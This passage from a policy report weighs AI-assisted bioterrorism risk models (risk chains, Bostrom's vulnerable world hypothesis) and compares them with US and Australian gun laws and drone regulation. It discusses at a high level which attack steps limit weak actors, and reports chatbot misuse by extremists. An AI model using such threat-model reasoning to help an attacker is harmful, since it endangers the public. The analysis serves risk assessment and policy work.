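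If each of the 981,000 people had a one in a million chance per year, the combined yearly chance would be 62 percent. Righetti's figure is much lower because it implies a chance of close to one in 100 million per capable person. The risk also rises only sevenfold while the number of capable people rises elevenfold, since he assumes that the newcomers are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave a median estimate of 0.6 percent for the AI scenario. Righetti's own estimate for that scenario is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 0.15 to 13 percent.

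### When a project has many steps

The at-least-one formula gives everyone the same chance, which is unrealistic if the capable people include both students and governments. *Who Should We Fear More* (Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, 2020) models actors of differing power using a "risk chain", a series of independent steps that an attacker must pass between forming the intention and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. It is near zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near one for the strongest. In the model, power follows a power law, with many weak actors and very few strong ones.

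An actor has to pass every step to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose weak actors make a million attempts, with a 0.1 chance of passing each step, and strong actors make ten attempts, with a 0.9 chance. With six steps, a weak attempt succeeds one time in a million (0.1^6), and a strong one succeeds 53 percent of the time (0.9^6). The table gives the expected number of successes for chains of different lengths.

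| Steps in the chain | Successes from a million weak attempts | Successes from ten strong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 100 | 6.6 |

Removing a step multiplies the weak actors' successes by ten but the strong actors' by only about 1.1, because the strong would probably have passed it anyway. Weak actors therefore overtake strong ones in total successes when the number of steps falls from six to five. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in the full model. An attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous, but weak actors could quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps fell.

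A tool can also help weak actors without removing any step. If it doubled their chance of success at each of the six steps, from 0.1 to 0.2, a million attempts would produce 64 successes instead of one. Modest help with every step can therefore matter more than complete help with one.

The table leaves out two things that could change which group is more dangerous. A strong actor may do more harm with each success. At five steps, if each success by a strong actor killed ten times as many people as one by a weak actor, strong actors would still cause more than four-fifths of the deaths. But a government that could carry out an attack may never want to, and the table doesn't account for this. If strong actors made one attempt for every ten the table assumes, they would expect about 0.5 successes at six steps, and weak actors would already be expected to succeed more often.

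### One step much harder than the rest

The steps in a real project are rarely equally hard. Sandberg and Nelson found that when difficulty varies, the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can do. Suppose weak actors have a 0.9 chance of passing each of five steps but pass the sixth only once in ten million tries. A million attempts would then yield about 0.06 successes on average. Perfect help with all five easy steps would raise this only to 0.1, whereas help that raised the chance of passing the hard step tenfold would raise it to about 0.6. A government that wants to stop weak actors should therefore find the hardest step and make sure nobody can bypass it.

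Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, claims to have found that step for new biological agents. He argues that a designer cannot calculate how a new organism will behave outside the laboratory, because its behavior depends mostly on its surroundings and very little on the organism itself. The designer would have to test it repeatedly under realistic conditions, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. He doubts that even a superintelligent AI could avoid it, because reasoning cannot supply the missing data about the world.

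If Montague is right, lone attackers and very small groups can't produce a new agent capable of global catastrophe. Most states could, but they have easier ways to make war. He worries most about ideologically driven organisations that can pool their members' resources, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. He sees little value in restricting access to laboratory tools, because any group able to carry out the hard step could easily get round the restrictions, which also slow the researchers who develop treatments. He would prefer intelligence agencies to look for the large programme that the hard step requires, and would rather attackers bought from ordinary suppliers, where they leave a trail.

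Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson. By his account, they argued that weak actors together pose most of the danger, but conceded that one very hard step might invalidate that conclusion. In their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson put the emphasis nearly the other way round. They name a powerful actor as the likely perpetrator and make the rise of weak actors conditional on steps disappearing. They also list the limiting effect of the hardest step among the model's results. Montague's conclusion is thus close to a special case of the model he criticises. The open factual question is how many hard steps remain and how hard they are.

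His own answer to that is an argument, and he offers no experiment or survey to support the factor of tens of millions. A much smaller factor would not rule out all weak actors. His reasoning also covers only new agents. He accepts that someone could use a known disease, but regards this as much less dangerous because doctors would recognise it and know how to respond. That may rule out a threat to civilisation, but an outbreak could still kill thousands.

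### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The atomic bomb made from glass, metal and a battery is the extreme case of a chain with almost no steps. Bostrom begins the story in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, and imagines that Szilard also saw how easily anyone could set one off. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and each explanation spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, some of the dismissed students will guess the reason. Once the secret is out, the police can try to confiscate glass and batteries, but both are too common, and individuals destroy many cities. Bostrom's optimistic version of what follows includes informants, constant police raids and on-the-spot executions for people who keep forbidden materials.

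He uses the story to introduce the "vulnerable world hypothesis". It holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from breaking the law in secret, and no institution can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely. Most want ordinary things such as money and comfort, but an "apocalyptic residual" of actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks confidence that it is false would be unreasonable.

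The apocalyptic residual corresponds to p in the at-least-one formula. Bostrom expects that for almost any terrible act, a small fraction of people would choose it, whether from hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion or out of curiosity. If enough people are able to carry out the act, some of them will also want to. He adds that the act would become more tempting once somebody had done it and everyone knew it was possible. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that people act independently.

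Bostrom illustrates the trade-off between ease and destructiveness with three cases. If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, civilisation would clearly be vulnerable. If a bomb of a few kilotons took five semi-skilled people a year to make, it might not be, since most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

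Extending the at-least-one formula shows how steep the trade-off is. Suppose that it takes 200 destroyed cities to devastate civilisation, but only one pathogen release. An even chance of devastation would then require about 200 expected successes with the bomb, but only 0.7 with the pathogen. The pathogen could therefore be nearly 300 times harder to use than the bomb and be just as dangerous to civilisation. Easy nukes would belong in the empty cell of the earlier table, with many holders and large harm per use. Like firearms, they would do their total harm through many separate events, but each would be catastrophic.

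### Surveillance and its critics

Bostrom concludes that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" for inventions of this kind, in some scenarios before anyone invents the technology. He also suggests narrower measures against some of the dangers. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, license hobbyists, and let a few closely monitored companies provide a sensitive service so that customers would not need to own the machine. These measures would leave ordinary life mostly unchanged, but they depend on officials knowing in advance which technology to watch.

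Surveillance on the larger scale would produce many false alarms. Suppose it covers a million capable people, one of whom is planning an attack. Even if it always catches the plotter and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, the police would have about 1,000 innocent suspects along with the real one.

Bostrom writes that he will say "almost nothing" about the possible downsides of stronger policing and global governance, because people already know them well. In a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that anyone looking for new dangers that more government could prevent should also look for new dangers it could cause. He cites the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law, arguing that it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster under weak government against an equally unlikely one under strong government. Hanson would start by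 improving governance, so that societies could gain its benefits with fewer of its downsides.

Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, and says he has never seen a data series that shows it for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Sandberg, who reported in 2018 that he had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Sandberg estimated that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and said that heavier weapons need large support teams.

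The stable pattern of terrorist attacks over four decades, described earlier, fits Hanson's view and is good evidence that the danger has not grown so far. It is much weaker evidence about Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns an invention that nobody has yet made. We should expect a stable pattern before such an invention, whether or not one is coming.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts much of the hypothesis but wants to identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which one is black. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping which technologies depend on which others and marking the dangerous branches. He answers the objection that technology is too complex to map by saying that people have often declared things impossible shortly before someone did them. Szilard's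 dilemma is a harder problem, because attackers could use the same map as governments to find the dangers, unless its makers kept the worst parts secret.

His other proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković points out that its membership can change, and argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies create many of its members. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after being persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution. A fictional example can't show how common this is. But if he is right, heavy surveillance could radicalise people and so offset some of its own benefit. If it stopped half of all attacks but doubled the number of people who wanted to attempt one, the expected number of successful attacks would stay the same.

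### Lone attackers, organised groups and states

Debates about AI and biology have often centred on a person working alone. In 2023, the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought a box of test tubes to a briefing next to the White House. Its contents could have caused a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, recount the episode and accept the concern behind it, but they argue that AI safety work now focuses too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist". Rebecca Hersman once ran the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson co-authored the risk chain model, in which powerful actors are the more likely perpetrators.

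Hersman and Nelson argue that companies and researchers pay much less attention to states and terrorist groups than to individuals. They also object that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help to cause a pandemic, but do not say whether the same models could help with chemical weapons or improvised explosives. These projects involve different steps, so a model's results on one do not show how it would do on another. They also warn that someone who asks about explosives today may be rehearsing for a biological attack. They want governments and AI companies to share information with each other, because governments hold the intelligence on hostile groups and companies can see how suspicious users behave.

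There are already signs that organised groups use AI. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) reports that members of Islamic State have consulted AI about home-made bombs and remote-controlled vehicles, and that the Nigerian extremist group Boko Haram has used it to plan attacks and fix weapons. Conventional attacks like these are much more likely than an engineered epidemic, but much smaller in scale.

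Mauroni is more sceptical in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He doubts that an angry loner could turn correct instructions into a working biological weapon without making a mistake or telling anyone, and asks why such a person wouldn't simply buy a rifle. He grants that AI might help with the middle of the project, but thinks the beginning and the end would remain big obstacles. He is also unpersuaded by the focus on groups, and challenges its supporters to name an existing one with such ambitions. Bostrom's examples, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, did seek biological and nuclear weapons, but that was decades ago. Like Montague, Mauroni thinks it would be easier to find and stop hostile actors than to regulate AI.

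Measured by expected harm, the complaint about weapons is weaker than the complaint about attackers. Righetti estimates that his AI scenario would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. AI would have to cause more than 2,700 extra deadly terrorist attacks a year, over ten times the historical rate, to kill as many people at the average toll that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found. Righetti's estimate could be ten times too high, and chemical attacks can kill many more people than the average attack, so neither kind of weapon should be neglected. But it is reasonable to put most of the effort into epidemics.

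Righetti's figures do not establish that the effort should go mainly towards lone attackers. He studied only individuals and very small groups, and says that misuse by states needs a separate analysis, so his figures cannot show which kind of attacker is more dangerous. If causing an epidemic still requires one hard step, as Montague believes, most of the danger comes from organisations. If AI makes every step somewhat easier, individuals could become the greater danger.

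AI companies have different ways to hinder weak and strong actors. Refusals and filters on a public model mainly affect people who have no better source of help. A state can train its own model, hire specialists or try to steal a company's weights, so protecting the weights matters more against states than any filter does. A terrorist group falls somewhere between the two, and may have money and members but no experts. It can also divide a project among many accounts, which makes the project harder for a company to detect.

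## Firearms and drones: rules for objects that many people own

Once people own hundreds of millions of guns or millions of drones, a government can no longer control them by keeping them scarce. It can still regulate who may buy them, which versions shops may sell, and where and how owners may carry, fire or fly them. American gun law mainly regulates who may buy a gun, while drone law mainly regulates where and how people fly. Both apply their strictest rules to a few versions that could do far more harm than the rest.

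American gun rules have to deal mainly with small events, because mass shootings cause only about 1 percent of gun deaths, even by the Gun Violence Archive's broad count. In 2025 the archive counted more than 14,600 gun deaths, excluding suicides, and at least 407 mass shootings, according to preliminary figures in Newswav's *Over 40,000 shot in US in 2025, gun violence archive reports*. Pew Research Center reports that the archive counted 502 mass shootings in 2024 and 690 in 2021.

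In the FBI's 2024 data, summarised by Pew, handguns account for 53 percent of gun murders and rifles, including those often called "assault weapons", for 3 percent. For most of the rest, the police did not record the type of gun. A ban on assault-style rifles might prevent some of the worst shootings, but it would not prevent most everyday killings.

### Checking the buyer

Federal law bars several groups from owning guns, including people convicted of serious crimes and people under certain domestic violence orders. A licensed dealer must send each buyer's details to an FBI system, which usually returns a result within minutes. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* explains that the dealer may go ahead with the sale if the check is unfinished after three business days. The man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015 got his pistol this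 way, because an FBI examiner had not found the record that should have blocked the sale.

Federal law doesn't require private sellers to run background checks. Nobody counts these transfers, but surveys cited in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* suggest that people get between 28 and 43 percent of their guns from someone other than a licensed dealer. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia have extended checks to most private handgun sales.

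Some states go further and require a permit to purchase. The buyer applies to the police or another authority before going to a seller, so the check happens earlier and also covers private sales. Connecticut's 1995 law required handgun buyers to apply in person, complete at least eight hours of safety training and be at least 21. However, a permit holder can become ineligible before the permit expires, for example by committing a disqualifying crime. A handgun permit lasts 90 days in New Jersey, while a licence in New York lasts five years, according to Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes* (2018) reports that some states let permit holders skip further checks for up to five years.

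After a shooting, the police can trace a recovered gun by its serial number. The federal firearms agency, ATF, asks the manufacturer which wholesaler or shop received it, and the shop looks up the first buyer in its records. Congress has forbidden a central register of gun owners, so the agency can't look up the owner directly. Traces often end at the first sale, and the police can't trace a home-made gun that has no serial number. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a rule that treats many kits for making such guns as firearms, so sellers must add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers.

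### Why machine guns have their own rules

American law treats machine guns, which keep firing while the shooter holds down the trigger, much more strictly than pistols. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, a buyer must register the weapon, submit fingerprints, wait for federal approval and pay a $200 tax, which in 1934 was close to $5,000 in today's money. In 1986, Congress also banned civilians from owning any machine gun made after May of that year. This capped the legal supply at roughly 176,000, and one now often costs tens of thousands of dollars.

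The law therefore restricts a weapon more tightly the more harm one use can do. Handgun rules treat most buyers as harmless and check for exceptions, whereas machine-gun rules keep the weapon rare for everyone. Congress sharpened this distinction in 2025 by limiting the $200 tax, from January 2026, to machine guns and "destructive devices" such as grenades. The tax no longer applies to silencers or short-barrelled rifles.

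Crimes with lawfully registered machine guns are extremely rare, which suggests that strict rules can work even in a country with nearly 400 million other guns. But the buyers were also willing to undergo a long federal check and able to afford the price, so this record does not show how the same weapons would be used if they were cheap.

Congress wanted to keep machine guns scarce while regulating ordinary guns lightly, but that boundary has been hard to enforce because ordinary guns can be modified to fire much faster. In 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people with rifles fitted with bump stocks, which use the recoil to make an ordinary rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The government banned bump stocks by reclassifying them as machine guns, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they did not meet the statute's definition. Criminals also fit pistols with small illegal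 parts that make them fully automatic. ATF recovered 5,454 of these parts between 2017 and 2021, more than six times as many as in the previous five years.

### What a decade of reviews found

RAND, an American research organisation, has spent ten years assessing which gun laws work. Its fifth and last scheduled review (RAND, 2026) covers 207 studies of 18 types of policy, up from 67 studies in the first edition. RAND rates the evidence for each effect as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive, with "supportive" the strongest. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) lists the main ratings.

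| Policy | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe storage, to keep guns from children | Fewer gun suicides, accidents and gun homicides among the young | Supportive |
| Stand-your-ground laws, which widen the right to kill in self-defence | More homicides | Supportive |
| Carry permits for anyone who meets basic criteria | More homicides and violent crime | Supportive |
| Background checks by dealers | Fewer gun homicides | Moderate |
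| Background checks on private sales | Fewer homicides overall | Moderate |
| Waiting periods | Fewer gun suicides and fewer homicides overall | Moderate |
| Permits to purchase | Fewer gun homicides and fewer homicides overall | Limited |
| Permits to purchase, and bans on large magazines | Fewer or less deadly mass shootings | Limited |

These ratings describe the strength of the evidence, so a law rated "limited" may save more lives than one rated "moderate". Most combinations of a policy and an outcome are rated "inconclusive" or lower, as The Trace (2024), a news site about gun violence, noted of an earlier edition. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* attributes the gaps to difficult methods and decades of low federal spending on the subject, and warns against treating them as proof that the laws have no effect.

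Mass shootings are especially hard to study because even the United States has too few of them for the effect of a change in one state's law to show clearly. Deaths and injuries from everyday shootings are easier to measure, but researchers still have to separate the effect of a law from everything else that changed at the same time. Studies of purchase permits show how difficult that is.

### Permit laws in Connecticut and Missouri

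Gun homicides fell in Connecticut after its permit law took effect in 1995, but they fell in most other states too. To estimate what would have happened without the law, a team led by Kara Rudolph at Johns Hopkins University built a "synthetic Connecticut", a weighted mix of other states whose gun homicide rates had closely matched Connecticut's before 1995. Over the next ten years, Connecticut had 40 percent fewer gun homicides than the synthetic version. Homicides committed without a gun showed no similar drop, as one would expect if the permits were responsible.

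The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *5 Problems with the New Study 'Proving' that More Background Checks Lowered* that the synthetic state was 72 percent Rhode Island, where gun homicides had risen unusually in the late 1990s. Aaron Brown, a risk manager whom Reason consulted, argued that Rhode Island's rise was therefore what needed explaining, since Connecticut had only followed the national trend. Reason also objected that the numbers were small, counting just 52 extra murders in Rhode Island from 1997 to 2005.

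Reason also suspected the researchers of choosing a convenient end date. Connecticut's gun homicide rate rose by 66 percent between 2005 and 2012, while Rhode Island's fell by 20 percent. Daniel Webster, one of the researchers, replied that such forecasts become less reliable after ten years. In a state as small as Connecticut, one catastrophe can also distort the statistics on everyday violence. The Sandy Hook school shooter murdered 27 people in 2012, including his mother, and without those deaths the rise would have been about 30 percent.

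Later work extended the comparison to 2017 and still found a 28 percent reduction (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022, *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*). The longer period addresses much of the complaint about the end date, but it also suggests that the original estimate of 40 percent was too high.

Missouri provides the opposite test, because in August 2007 it repealed a permit law that dated from 1921. Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History*, compared Missouri with the eight states on its borders, none of which changed its permit rules during the study. Missouri's gun homicide rate rose by 1.4 per 100,000 people, from 4.7 in 1999–2007 to 6.1 in 2008–2016, while the neighbours' average rose by 0.2, from 4.2 to 4.4. If Missouri's rate would otherwise have risen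 by the same amount as its neighbours' average, the repeal added 1.2 gun homicides per 100,000 people a year.

That assumption could be wrong, because the repeal came just before a deep recession, which may have affected violent states differently from peaceful ones. Hasegawa and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with two groups of neighbouring states, one that started with more gun homicides than Missouri and one that started with fewer. The estimated increases were 1.3 and 0.9 per 100,000, or between 17 and 27 percent. In a state of about six million people, that is roughly 54 to 78 deaths a year.

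They also repeated the analysis for other states, as if each had repealed a permit law on the same day as Missouri. In one version of this test, only two of 38 states showed a larger effect than Missouri, and in the other, only one of 37 did. Unrest in Ferguson, a suburb of St Louis, might have raised the later figures, but the result held when the data stopped in 2013, the year before the unrest. The most serious remaining problem is that Missouri adopted a stand-your-ground law at the same time as the repeal. Of 16 other states that passed such laws within a few years of Missouri, only Oklahoma showed a larger rise in either test, so the stand-your-ground law probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

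Other methods give different estimates of the effect. A synthetic-control study reviewed by Degli Esposti and colleagues estimated the rise in Missouri's gun homicides at 47 percent. The research teams also overlap considerably. One academic co-authored seven of the 17 studies in the review, and Webster worked on both the Connecticut study and the Missouri one. The evidence is a narrow basis for a national policy because it comes from two states and a small group of researchers.

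Wider comparisons point the same way. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* associates permits for all guns with 18.3 percent fewer gun homicides, although the margin of error runs from 1.9 to 32 percent. It found no clear change where a state had universal background checks without permits. Eighteen percent of the gun homicides in 2024 would be about 2,800 people, more than five times the number who died in mass shootings. (The possible saving is smaller, since some states already require permits.)

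Weak compliance may explain why background checks alone achieve less. After Washington State extended them to private sales, gun owners rallied in the state capital under the slogan "I will not comply", and many law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce a similar law there. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that the number of checks did not measurably rise in either state. Permits are harder to ignore, because a buyer has to deal with an official before any sale. I think the case that permits save lives is fairly good, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. Such evidence may not keep a law in force, however, because since 2022 the Supreme Court has judged gun laws by whether they fit the country's historical tradition of regulation, not by how many deaths they prevent.

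### Australia and the difference between mass shootings and everyday deaths

In April 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within weeks, Australia's governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, which fire a new round with each pull of the trigger. They bought back about 650,000 guns and required every owner to hold a licence, show a good reason for owning a gun and register each weapon. The ban was meant to prevent rare mass shootings, while the licensing and registration rules also applied to everyday violence.

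In a 2016 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones counted 13 mass shootings with at least five deaths in Australia between 1979 and 1996, and none from 1997 to May 2016. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 14 in the second period. If such attacks happen independently, the chance of seeing none is less than one in a million. The true chance is higher because killers sometimes copy one another, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for so long a gap.

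Something other than the ban could still explain Australia's years without a mass shooting. New Zealand kept semi-automatic rifles legal and also went many years without a mass shooting after 1997, as Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker pointed out in 2011. Then in 2019 a gunman used semi-automatic weapons to kill 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. That attack makes it seem more likely that New Zealand, a small country, had just been lucky, so its earlier record is weaker evidence that the Australian ban did nothing.

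The effect on everyday deaths is much less certain. One study discussed by Degli Esposti and colleagues compared Australia with a weighted mix of 28 other countries and found a significant fall in homicides after the buyback but none in suicides. Chapman and his co-authors found that gun deaths fell faster after 1996 than before, but because suicides and homicides without guns fell even more, the team could not attribute the change to the law. *A critical Response to “How firearm legislation impacts firearm mortality”* objects to a claim that nearly all the Australian studies show a benefit, noting that some found none.

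Mass shootings and total gun deaths can follow different trends because mass shootings account for so few of the deaths. The 13 Australian attacks killed 104 people in 18 years, about six a year, when guns killed roughly 600 Australians annually. Ending mass shootings would have lowered total gun deaths by about 1 percent, too little to detect in the yearly figures. A government has to measure the two separately and may need a different rule for each. Limits on rapid-fire weapons seem better suited to preventing mass shootings, while checks on buyers seem better suited to preventing ordinary homicides.

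Neither kind of rule gives complete protection. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them had a gun licence and six registered weapons. New South Wales responded by limiting most owners to four guns, and the federal parliament approved another buyback.

### Why victims can rarely sue gun makers

American law also determines who pays for the damage. In the late 1990s, more than 30 cities and counties sued gun companies over the cost of shootings. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against makers and sellers for crimes others commit with their products. Its supporters argued that companies selling working products lawfully should not pay for a stranger's crime, and that the suits could bankrupt the industry.

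Despite the immunity, victims can sue over a defective gun, a sale to someone the seller should have known was dangerous, or a company's knowing violation of a law on sales or marketing. Sandy Hook families used the last exception to sue Remington, which made the killer's rifle, arguing that its advertising broke Connecticut's consumer law. The company's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico sued American manufacturers, accusing them of helping traffickers supply its drug cartels, but in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred the suit.

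The main objection, which follows from the theory of liability set out earlier, is that a manufacturer that never pays for shootings has little financial reason to make its guns harder to misuse. For example, the small parts that turn pistols into machine guns fit some designs much more easily than others. In 2024, Chicago sued Glock, whose pistols are the best known for being converted this way. The next year, California passed a law that bars dealers from selling easily converted pistols starting in July 2026, and Glock announced that it would replace much of its range. Companies can evidently change their designs when they face a lawsuit or the loss of a market, although nobody has shown how many lives such changes would save.

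### Drones: rules that begin with weight

Rules for civilian drones first addressed accidents. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a task force which drones were light enough to exempt from registration. The task force assumed that an object hitting someone's head with 80 joules of energy had a 30 percent chance of killing them, and that a small drone would fall at about 25 metres a second. A 250-gram drone falling at that speed has about 78 joules of energy (half its mass times the square of its speed). After allowing for how often drones fail and the small chance that a falling one would hit someone's head, the task force expected fewer than one death in 20 million hours of flight.

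The United States and the European Union (EU) both use 250 grams as an important threshold, and their rules are broadly similar.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Drones of 250 grams or more, and all drones flown for work | Operators of drones of 250 grams or more, or with a camera (toys excepted) |
| Remote identification | Drones that need registration, enforced since March 2024 | Most new models of 250 grams or more, since January 2024 |
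| Test for the pilot | Free online test for hobbyists, formal exam and certificate for others | Online test from 250 grams, and a further exam for flying heavier drones near people |
| Ordinary flights | Within sight, up to about 120 metres | Within sight, up to 120 metres |
| Extra approval | Drones of 25 kilograms or more, and flights outside the standard rules | The same, with aircraft-style certification for carrying people or dangerous goods |

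Drone rules are stricter when a crash would be more dangerous. In the EU, a drone lighter than 250 grams may fly over bystanders, but not over crowds. One weighing nearly 25 kilograms must usually stay at least 150 metres from homes and businesses. American rules for flying over people depend partly on how much energy a falling drone would transfer to someone it hit. In January 2026, Britain lowered the weight at which pilots must take a test from 250 grams to 100 grams.

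Remote identification works like a number plate that broadcasts by radio. The drone transmits an identifying number, its position and height, and the location of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby can pick up the signal with a suitable phone, but only officials can match the number to a registered owner. Police should be able to use the system to find a careless pilot during the flight, whereas a gun trace starts after a crime and can take days.

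No-fly zones directly limit how people use drones. American drone pilots need permission to fly near most airports, and must keep away from large stadiums during major games and from most of the airspace around Washington. European countries set their own zones. The Chinese company DJI, which makes most consumer drones, used to program its drones not to take off in many restricted places. In January 2025 it replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. No American rule required the blocks, and DJI argued that operators were responsible for obeying the restrictions.

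### How many pilots comply

Registration figures are a poor measure of compliance. The FAA had more than 800,000 registrations in 2025, but a single registration covers every drone a hobbyist owns, and nobody knows how many pilots never registered. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that many police forces knew little about remote identification, and that the FAA had set no date for giving them a simple way to look up owners. A pilot who builds a drone from parts can also leave out the remote identification transmitter.

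The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports. An Associated Press analysis found that drones were involved in nearly two-thirds of the near-collisions that airline pilots reported in 2024 at the 30 busiest American airports. In August 2024 the FAA announced fines totalling $341,413 for 27 people, for violations over about 20 months. Even if many of the reports to the FAA were mistaken, a drone pilot who broke the rules had little reason to expect a fine.

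Hobby drones have done modest damage so far. By the end of 2025 none was known to have brought down an airliner, though some had hit other aircraft. In January 2025, one made a hole in the wing of a plane fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, putting it out of service for several days. The drone's pilot, who had been trying to look at the fire, pleaded guilty. He did not intend to hurt anyone, but grounding a firefighting plane while houses were burning could have caused much more harm than the damage to the wing.

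### From nuisance to weapon

The rules assume that the main danger is a drone falling on someone. That assumption fails for armed drones, because the harm depends on what the drone carries and where the pilot aims it. In Ukraine, soldiers fit explosives to small racing-style drones that cost about $500 and steer them into vehicles or people. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage to Russian equipment. United Nations monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025.

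Most of these strikes still hurt only a few people each, but the harm per operation rises when someone uses many drones at once. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at several air bases. Ukraine said it had hit 41 military aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those destroyed. By either count, drones that each cost less than a family car destroyed bombers that Russia can no longer build. A state intelligence service spent about 18 months preparing the operation, so it isn't evidence that an amateur could do the same. But it shows that a weight limit on each drone doesn't cap the total damage from an attack that uses many of them.

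Airports are vulnerable even to unarmed drones. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick for much of three days and disrupted travel for about 140,000 passengers. The police never established who was responsible. Reported sightings also closed Copenhagen and Oslo airports for several hours in September 2025, and Munich twice the following month. European officials were already worried about Russian sabotage at the time.

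People often misidentify lights in the sky. During a wave of sightings in New Jersey in late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips and judged only about 100 worth following up. Officials concluded that the objects were lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. Airport closures cause real losses, but the number of sightings is weak evidence of how many hostile drones there are.

### Import bans and the power to shoot back

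The United States has responded partly by restricting supply. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before it goes on sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and important components. It has since exempted some products until January 2027. Owners may keep flying the drones they have, and shops may still sell models approved earlier. The government's concerns included attacks, spying and dependence on Chinese factories. The restriction may reduce that dependence in the long run, but attackers can still use drones already in circulation.

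Governments are giving police new powers to stop drone attacks in progress. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime, and jamming its radio link is normally illegal too. For years, only a few federal agencies had permission to do either. The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of a defence bill, extended the power to state and local police who complete federal training. The federal government had also begun to fund equipment for the states hosting the 2026 football World Cup. Germany's cabinet agreed in October 2025 to let the federal police shoot down drones.

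Such powers carry their own risks, because a jammer can disrupt other radio signals and a disabled drone falls on whatever is below it. Jamming doesn't work against drones that steer themselves or are controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and armies already use both kinds in Ukraine. Trained staff and several kinds of equipment can be worth the cost at a stadium or an airport, but not at most other places.

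### What gun and drone rules have in common

The rules for firearms and drones both let many people own something dangerous, and both allow some of the resulting harm. Guns kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, while civilian drones kill almost none. Neither set of rules specifies a number of deaths that would automatically lead to stricter limits. The amount of harm allowed depends on politics, on the benefits that owners claim and, for guns in the United States, on a constitutional right.

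Firearm and drone rules both try to link the object to a person so that the person can be punished for misuse. This works best against people who expect to return to normal life afterwards. A careless hobbyist fears a fine, and a man who sells guns to criminals may fear a trace, but someone who plans to die in an attack fears neither. Permits can stop such an attacker before the purchase, and counter-drone equipment can stop one during the attempt, so both matter more here than serial numbers do. Identity checks on AI users would also be weak against attackers who don't fear punishment.

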